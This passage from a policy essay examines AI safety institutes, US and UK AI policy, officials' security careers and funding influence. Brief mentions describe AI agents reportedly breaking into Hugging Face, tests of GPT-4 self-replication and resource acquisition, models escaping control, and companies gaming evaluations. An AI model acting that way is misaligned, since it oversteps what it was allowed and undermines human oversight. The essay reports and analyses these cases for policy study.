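| European Union | AI Office | Regulator | No |
| France | INESIA, for AI evaluation and security | Coordinates existing state bodies | No |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Small unit of a government technology agency | Yes |
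| Kenya | No details announced | | |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | University research center | Yes |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Part of a state research institute | Yes |
| United States | CAISSI | Testing unit of a measurement agency | No |

The EU AI Office is the only member of the network that can punish a frontier developer. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. Its enforcement power makes cooperation awkward, because a company that speaks frankly to a research institute may not want the same information to reach a regulator.

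#### Joint tests

The members' practical work together has mostly been joint testing. For the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1, covering general knowledge, invented facts and performance in different languages. A second exercise followed in February 2025.

In the network's third joint test, whose results were published in July 2025, members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Members also examined how well one model can judge another's behavior, since human experts cannot read every record of a large test. The organizers cared more about finding problems in their methods than about the models' scores.

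Araujo and colleagues worried that each new institute would add less if all of them ran the same general tests. Testing in many languages is one good way to avoid this duplication, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Malay or Kiswahili, and no single institute has speakers of all these languages.

#### The American role since 2025

The Trump administration gave up US leadership of the international network. The US institute did not attend the Paris summit, and nine network members took part in the July 2025 exercise without the United States. By then the administration had renamed the US institute a center and ordered it to resist foreign regulation.

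In December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name left out "safety", which probably made it easier for the United States to stay a member. It also described the network's work fairly accurately. The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and in Seoul in July 2026.

American cooperation with Britain held up better than American leadership of the international network. The two countries' testers published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Britain has also made separate agreements with Australia and Germany, which would limit the damage if the network became less active.

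Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that the network grow into an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would begin with shared tests and eventually inspect data centers, and countries that refused to take part could lose access to advanced chips. The plan depended on national governments regulating their own developers first. Trump revoked the American reporting requirement four months after the paper appeared, and China, which would have to be part of any such system, has never joined the network.

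### Should knowledge come before rules?

The institutes test models for a fairly short list of dangers. Araujo and colleagues cite critics who argue that companies can game such tests, and that examining a model by itself reveals little about the harm it does once a hospital or a social network adopts it. In the House of Commons in May 2026, the Labour politician Anneliese Dodds said that the UK institute's tests had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualized images, and asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach, according to Westminster Brief.

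Tests were always unlikely to have prevented the harm from Grok, which came largely from what xAI let users do with the model. The institute could not have ordered the company to change it. The minister replied that existing law already made some of the images illegal. The case is therefore a better argument for stronger regulators than for a different kind of test.

The institute's closeness to the companies it tests is a harder problem. It hires from them, signs confidentiality agreements with them and needs their permission to see unreleased models, so its staff have a reason to avoid public disputes with them. Critics also fear that a friendly arrangement makes politicians see less need for legislation.

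Araujo and colleagues reply that testers who cannot punish anyone will learn more, and can pass their expertise to regulators. There is good evidence that companies share a lot under this arrangement. In a March 2026 written answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan credited the institute's close work with developers for the many weaknesses it had found. The institute's report on its own failed test also counts in its favor, because the report embarrassed the institute and described bad behavior by models from two of its most important partners.

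The British government argues more broadly that the state needs its own scientists before it can write sensible rules. American experience supports this. US officials picked a chip measurement in 2022 that they had to replace a year later, and a reporting threshold in 2023 that was a poor indicator of what a model could do. A government that relies on companies to explain the technology will also find it hard to tell when those companies are wrong.

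But this argument puts knowledge before rules, and after three years Britain has only the knowledge. Starmer's government promised an AI bill that never appeared, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no movement under Burnham by September 2026. Burnham's government has since proposed changes to a cyber security bill and, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, objected that the plans announced on October 12 contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

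The temporary loss of access strengthens her criticism. If Parliament required developers to submit models before selling them in Britain, a company would have a legal reason to resist a White House request to withhold them. But it might also release its models in Britain later, or not at all. The European Union has taken that risk, but its enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026, so it is too early to know whether its regulators will learn more than Britain's testers.

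## How cyber and national security careers shaped the approach

The British and American institutes drew up similar lists of dangers, with cyber attacks and biological weapons near the top. American officials who had spent years on hacking, espionage and competition with China chose methods that reflected their careers. They may also have seen AI as an extension of those problems, but this explains the list of dangers less well, because officials with quite different backgrounds repeatedly arrived at the same one.

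### Officials from hacking, intelligence and China policy

Ben Buchanan had written two books on hacking before he joined the Biden White House. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), he explained how governments alarm one another by breaking into each other's networks, even for defensive reasons. In *The Hacker and the State* (2020), he argued that governments gain more by using hacking for quiet spying and sabotage than for threats. He told ChinaTalk that he was working on cyber operations when he took up AI around 2014 or 2015, partly because hacking seemed to him a game of cops and robbers, while AI raised bigger questions about intelligence and humanity.

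By 2020 Buchanan was running a project on cyber and AI at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In a *Foreign Affairs* essay that summer, excerpted in CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, he called computing power "a powerful point of leverage between nations". Engineers already knew that AI needed fast chips, and Buchanan added the strategist's idea that one country could use this need against another. In a longer CSET paper that year, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, he also addressed harms outside security, warning of "insidious bias" in AI systems and seeking both technical and policy remedies.

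Jason Matheny, who brought Buchanan into government, had directed IARPA, which funds risky research for American intelligence. He founded CSET in January 2019 and served on the National Security Commission on AI. According to Fox News, he held three posts in the Biden White House, all with "national security" in the title. *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021) describes CSET as a place to prepare a generation of policymakers, with a focus on AI, advanced computing and biotechnology. Buchanan says that Matheny asked in the White House how many other technologies offered an opportunity like chips, and that the staff eventually did something similar with biology equipment.

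Saif Khan had written CSET papers on the chip supply chain, including one on why older chips are too slow and expensive for frontier AI. Tarun Chhabra, a lawyer, had worked on China strategy at CSET and the Brookings Institution, and before that on human rights and strategic planning for Barack Obama's NSC. All four had worked at CSET, which may explain their broad agreement better than their separate careers do.

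Anne Neuberger had the most cyber-focused career of the group. She spent more than a decade at the NSA, where she was the first chief risk officer and later ran the Cybersecurity Directorate. But she worked on AI mainly where it affected hacking, and the chip controls came from Chhabra's office. This suggests that a cyber background was not the main influence on AI policy.

### Officials with other backgrounds

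Officials with no background in security helped produce much the same policy as colleagues who had one. Bruce Reed had spent his career on domestic policy, including as Bill Clinton's domestic policy adviser, and Elizabeth Kelly came from economic policy. Both worked on Executive Order 14110, in which Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report to the government on their most powerful models. Kelly then ran the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models for cyber and biological dangers.

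Paul Christiano's background explains why US policy came to cover AI self-replication, a danger that AI safety researchers, unlike most cyber officials, had been discussing for years. In early 2023, his Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The White House had added self-replication to its testing list by July and to the reporting duty by October.

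The scholars at OSTP are better, though not conclusive, evidence that careers matter. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who studied fairness in algorithms, worked on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which was very different from NSM-25. The difference fits their careers, but the NSC's job is security and OSTP's is much broader, so the two staffs would probably have written different documents even with each other's backgrounds.

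### Habits carried over from cyber policy

| Habit | In cyber policy | In AI policy under Biden | In AI policy under Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Companies hire hackers to attack their own networks | Definition in Executive Order 14110, section 3 | Joint exercises with companies, NSPM-11, section 4(c) |
| Voluntary sharing | Industry groups exchange warnings about attacks | July 2023 commitments | Clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409, section 2(d) |
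| One point of contact | Homeland Security receives threat data under a 2015 law | US AISI, NSM-25, section 3.3(c) | CAISI's June 2025 mandate |
| Protection from spies | Agencies warn defense contractors about foreign hackers | NSM-25, section 3.2 | NSPM-11, section 4(c) |
| Offense and defense | The NSA breaks into networks and protects them | Cyber tests in NSM-25, section 3.3(f)(ii) | Early access for defenders, Executive Order 14409, section 3(b) |

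Red-teaming began with military exercises in which officers played the enemy, and computer security firms later adopted it. The Biden administration also applied it to harms outside security, such as bias. Biden's Executive Order 14110 included discriminatory outputs among the flaws that AI red-teams should look for. In August 2023, the White House backed an exercise at DEF CON, a hacking conference, where more than 2,000 people tried to make leading chatbots produce biased answers and other flawed outputs.

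Patching flaws works less well on an AI model than on ordinary software. An engineer who learns of a flaw in a program can usually find the faulty lines and replace them. A chatbot's weakness is spread across billions of weights, so a fix for one harmful prompt may fail when someone rewords the prompt.

The clearinghouse for software flaws in Trump's June 2026 order comes straight from cyber policy. Industries have run voluntary centers for sharing warnings since the late 1990s, and in 2015 Congress protected companies that share threat data from many lawsuits. Buchanan also borrowed from cyber policy. DARPA held a contest in 2016 to see whether machines could find and fix software flaws, and in 2023 he pushed for a new one using modern AI.

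Companies had also long complained about dealing with several agencies after a cyber attack. NSM-25 and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's mandate for CAISI each gave AI developers a single office to deal with.

Buchanan told The Cipher Brief in March 2024 that foreign governments were already targeting AI companies for espionage, but that private firms carry much of the burden of defending themselves. This is the usual division of responsibility in the United States. Buchanan also doubted that companies wanted government staff protecting their systems from the inside.

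Cyber specialists also tend to ask whether a tool helps attackers or defenders more. Buchanan examines how AI would change each step of an attack. He thinks defenders could eventually gain the advantage, because a developer could use a model to find flaws in its code before releasing it. The same reasoning supports giving banks and hospitals early access to a powerful model. It applies poorly to biology, because vaccinating a population takes much longer than sending out a software patch, which a company can do overnight.

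Biden's officials did not apply the latest lesson from cyber policy, that voluntary measures were failing, to AI. After criminals shut down the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the government imposed security rules on pipelines, and the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy attributed inadequate and inconsistent results to a lack of mandatory requirements. Applying that lesson would have meant requiring AI developers to protect their model weights. Officials probably did not do so because the government lacked the legal authority over weights that it already had over pipeline security.

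Readers can also easily mistake other AI policy for cyber policy. An Energy Department pilot project in NSM-25 is meant to combine computing and data sources to train and run large models, but the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, presents it as a way to improve cyber operations.

### The cybersecurity dilemma and China

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when the steps one country takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. For example, a country buys tanks to guard its border, its neighbor feels threatened and buys more, and both have spent money without becoming safer.

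In his 2017 book, Buchanan argued that hacking creates a particularly bad version of this problem. A government may break into a rival's networks for defensive reasons, either to learn what attacks the rival is planning or to prepare its own retaliation, which it must do in advance because gaining access can take months. If the rival discovers the intruders, it cannot tell whether they came to spy or to attack, because the same access allows both. It may assume the worst and respond in kind.

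Arms control offers little help with hacking because hacking tools, unlike missiles, become useless once a government reveals them to inspectors. Buchanan recommended better basic defenses, trust-building between pairs of governments, and one-sided gestures that gave something up, such as telling software makers about flaws. In 2020 he and Fiona Cunningham, a specialist on the Chinese military, wrote about how hacking could escalate a crisis between the United States and China.

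He applied some of this to AI in The Cipher Brief, where he drew the lesson from the Cuban missile crisis that rivals need reliable ways to talk. He noted that in November 2023 Biden and Xi Jinping had discussed managing AI risks. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

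His approach to chips was very different. He told ChinaTalk that his view was "always maximalist". When he explained the controls, he stressed Chinese military modernization and repression rather than how Beijing might interpret them. This position is compatible with his book, because a security dilemma involves steps that threaten a rival by accident. Biden's officials meant to hold back China's military, and Chinese leaders understood that. China had also been trying to make its own advanced chips for years before 2022.

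The dilemma fits AI-assisted hacking much better. If Chinese officials discovered an American model probing their networks, they would not know whether the NSA was studying their defenses or preparing an attack. American officials face the same uncertainty. Buchanan cites an Anthropic report, which he had no part in, about an operation attributed to China in which AI carried out key steps on its own.

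### Law, votes and measurement

#### The laws available

Biden could not count on Congress to pass an AI law, so he had to use existing presidential powers. The strong powers over frontier models before release came from security laws such as the Defense Production Act. Buchanan told The Cipher Brief that existing regulators handled AI in health care, housing and finance, where discrimination was already illegal, while the Commerce Department handled frontier models.

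Officials without a security background also used national security laws when they needed leverage, which suggests that the law mattered more than careers did. Gina Raimondo, a former governor and venture capitalist, used the Defense Production Act, and Lutnick, a financier, used export controls against Anthropic.

The legal powers available to a government cannot explain which dangers its AI safety institute focused on. A British government with a majority can normally pass the laws it wants, so it had less reason than the US government to base its approach on security powers. Yet the UK institute, first led by a technology investor, also concentrated on cyber attacks and biological risks.

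#### Support from both parties

Security appeals to both Republicans and Democrats, but they are divided over measures against discrimination. The House Science Committee (2026) unanimously approved a bill that would have the center measure "national security risks and economic security risks", among other risks. Senator Ted Cruz, by contrast, attacked NIST's "woke AI 'safety' standards" in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024).

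If officials chose security to win votes in Congress, their policies should be broader when they needed no votes. Biden needed none for Executive Order 14110, which included provisions on civil rights, workers and consumers. That is also evidence against the careers explanation, since drafters who cared only about security would have written a narrower order. The broad provisions fared worse than the security work after Trump took office, so politics better explains which policies survived than which ones officials first chose. The Democratic Congress that takes over in January 2027 will provide another test. If it adds discrimination and job losses to the center's tasks, the need for Republican votes was probably an important limit.

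#### What testers can measure

Cyber tests are relatively easy to score. If ease of measurement had driven policy, officials would also have taken up other harms that are easy to measure and left out those that are hard to measure.

Officials did not consistently choose CAISI's 2025 priorities by how easy they were to measure. Testers can measure some kinds of discrimination. In 2019, NIST found that many face recognition algorithms wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Yet the 2025 mandate omits discrimination, while Lutnick kept biosecurity in it, although biological uplift is much harder to measure. CAISI can also measure political bias when officials ask it to, and has counted how often Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. Ease of measurement better explains Trump's June 2026 order, which set deadlines for cyber tests but none for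 biological ones.

### What changed with the staff in 2025

If officials' careers determined which AI dangers the government focused on, that focus should have changed when Trump replaced Biden's staff. David Sacks was an investor, Scott Bessent had run a hedge fund, and Sean Cairncross became national cyber director after a career in law and Republican politics. The science office led the 2025 AI Action Plan, according to a hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026), and the NSC had little part in writing it.

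The new officials kept cyber, biological and chemical risks in CAISI's mandate of June 2025. A year later, Trump signed an order more focused on cyber than anything Biden's security staff had produced. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security.

The center's leaders also came from varied backgrounds. Chris Fall had worked in security, including in senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. His successor, Arvind Raman, had researched microscopy, human biomechanics and electronics manufacturing, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). CNA relays a report that Lutnick had asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the center around April 2026. Jay Clayton,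 who leads the Super Intelligence Force, is a lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) quotes him calling the technology a "national security issue", though by then he was also running the intelligence agencies.

This is strong evidence against a simple version of the careers claim, but it isn't conclusive. Biden's officials could have influenced their successors through the colleagues and documents they left behind. Christiano stayed, as did many specialists at the NSA and the national laboratories, and Lutnick's staff borrowed from NSM-25. Kratsios had also briefly led research at the Pentagon. However, Lutnick dropped content labeling and individual rights from the center's mandate, so he was not keeping cyber and biology just because they were already there.

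The dangers themselves also influenced policy. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* describes Trump's administration moving from a light touch in 2025 to a more active role in overseeing AI. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 is a better explanation for the change than the careers of Lutnick and Kratsios, who held their jobs throughout. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026), describes months of reported debate inside the administration about how far advanced models could speed up cyber attacks.

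Careers may have mattered more for policies that cost companies money. Biden's China specialists wanted tighter chip controls. Trump, whose advisers included investors, approved H200 sales to China and scaled back his June order after calls from Sacks and others in the industry. Lobbying and Trump's own preferences could also explain both decisions.

The government also lost people who understood AI when its staff changed. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the NSA's chief AI officer, Vinh Nguyen, whom he considered one of the best civil servants he had worked with, lost his job after pressure from the activist Laura Loomer.

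### The money behind the fellowships and think tanks

Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, paid for much of the early work on AI risk. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its critics think it bought influence over the government's priorities.

Politico reported in October 2023 that the foundation was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarizes the findings. Three senators helping Chuck Schumer with AI legislation each had a fellow, as did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow came directly from OpenAI. Critics in Politico's report feared that the network would steer Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies now.

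The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year placements, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Open Philanthropy, the institute's first funder, had also backed OpenAI early on. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* puts the initial funding at $2.9 million and counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One fellow at BIS studied whether export controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to place staff where they might write laws about the industry.

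Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen fellows for ideology, and lets the offices that host them direct their work. A person close to the institute told the Examiner that some fellows were skeptical of both export controls and effective altruism.

In December 2023, Politico reported that staff at RAND, the research organization Matheny has run since 2022, had given the White House substantial drafts for Executive Order 14110, especially section 4. In a letter to Matheny, Cruz repeated this and added that the order included all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress. He also cited $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023 for work on AI risks. Matheny had told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analysis had informed new export controls and a forthcoming executive action.

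A RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and RAND described its staff's contribution as initial recommendations on some provisions. The two accounts differ mainly over how much RAND wrote, and the drafts that could settle this are not public. The six recommendations are weak evidence of authorship, because people who had discussed the subject for years could easily have come up with the same ones.

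Cruz also went beyond his evidence. He wrote that Matheny was on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, but Anthropic says Matheny left it in December 2023. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, although its money comes mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He accused the administration of using AI rules to control speech, but a reporting duty about cyber attacks and biological weapons offers little support for that claim.

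The accusation against Buchanan concerns CSET, which the Washington Examiner reports received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. The Examiner also reports that Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. While Buchanan worked at the White House, Georgetown paid his salary and the federal government reimbursed the university, so Open Philanthropy was not paying him to make policy. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

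He and his colleagues had published their arguments for the chip controls by 2020, and Anthropic's founders started the company in 2021, which counts against the idea that the controls were designed to help it. Anthropic later urged Trump to keep the controls, and Buchanan, Chhabra and Kelly all went on to advise or work for the company. That is a fair reason to want longer waiting periods before officials take such work, but it doesn't show that they made decisions for the company's benefit.

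The funding complicates the claim that careers shaped the approach more than it proves corruption. Open Philanthropy supported both CSET's security specialists and researchers worried about AI escaping human control, and it ran a separate program on pandemics. Foundations usually fund people who already agree with them. A donor concerned about catastrophes could have helped some of these people build their careers and also drawn Washington's attention to biological weapons and loss of control. The careers and priorities would then match because the same donor had influenced both.

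### Criticisms of treating AI as a security matter

By January 2026, Washington viewed AI policy mainly in terms of security, according to *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy* (2026), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The center invited Buchanan to discuss what this outlook obscures and whether the United States is really in a "race" with China.

#### Discrimination and work

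Critics say that the focus on weapons distracts officials from people who lose a job or a loan because of an algorithm. Buchanan answered in Scripps News' *Biden's AI advisor speaks on AI policy* (2024) that AI policy is like a decathlon, in which the country cannot skip an event. He also defended the approach by telling The Cipher Brief that discrimination is illegal with or without AI.

Biden's orders partly support the criticism. In Executive Order 14110, he addressed discrimination at length, told the Labor Department to write good practices for employers, and told his economists to study job losses. But employers could ignore the advice on workers, whereas developers had to report security tests by law. Under Trump, the criticism is correct about the center, whose current mandate covers neither discrimination nor labor.

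#### Loss of control

Officials used to thinking about enemies may overlook harm that a model causes when no enemy is involved. In July 2026, AI experts and advocates wrote to the administration about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they noted that there was still no clear federal process for evaluating such dangers and asked for an investigation with independent auditors. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) had already pointed out that the June order gave no specifics on safety testing.

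Cyber tests already measure many of the skills a model would need to escape, but not whether it would use them without permission. Biden's security staff understood the difference, since they included self-replication in the reporting requirement and autonomous behavior in NSM-25. The gap in 2026 therefore comes from the Trump administration's choices and is not inherent in a security outlook.

#### A race with China

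The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, welcomed much of NSM-25 but warned against a "purely competitive approach". Its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) called for working with strategic competitors as well as allies, and for compulsory safety rules. Countries that fear losing to each other have a reason to shorten their tests.

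Defenders of competition say that China will build powerful AI whatever Washington does, and that a lead gives Americans time to be careful. Clayton used the first half of this argument to reject a pause in development. The second half holds only if someone uses the time for safety. Buchanan mostly wanted to use it to get models to soldiers and spies, though he also supported testing. Biden paired competition with talks and, in NSM-25, with work on international rules. In CAISI's 2025 mandate, Lutnick asked it to assess the state of international competition and resist burdensome foreign regulation, but did not mention cooperating with China on safety.

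#### Secrecy

Security officials are used to withholding information. In August 2026, a group of senators asked the administration to explain how it decides to restrict a model, including its process, standards and legal authority (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They requested an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary.

That format allows real secrets, such as the questions in a nuclear test, to be withheld. Security careers don't seem to be the main cause of the problem. Under Biden, when intelligence veterans worked throughout the White House, the US institute published its tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Britain's institute began publishing more under a former GCHQ official. American assessments halted in 2026 on instructions from Cairncross, who had not come from the intelligence agencies, and other officials.
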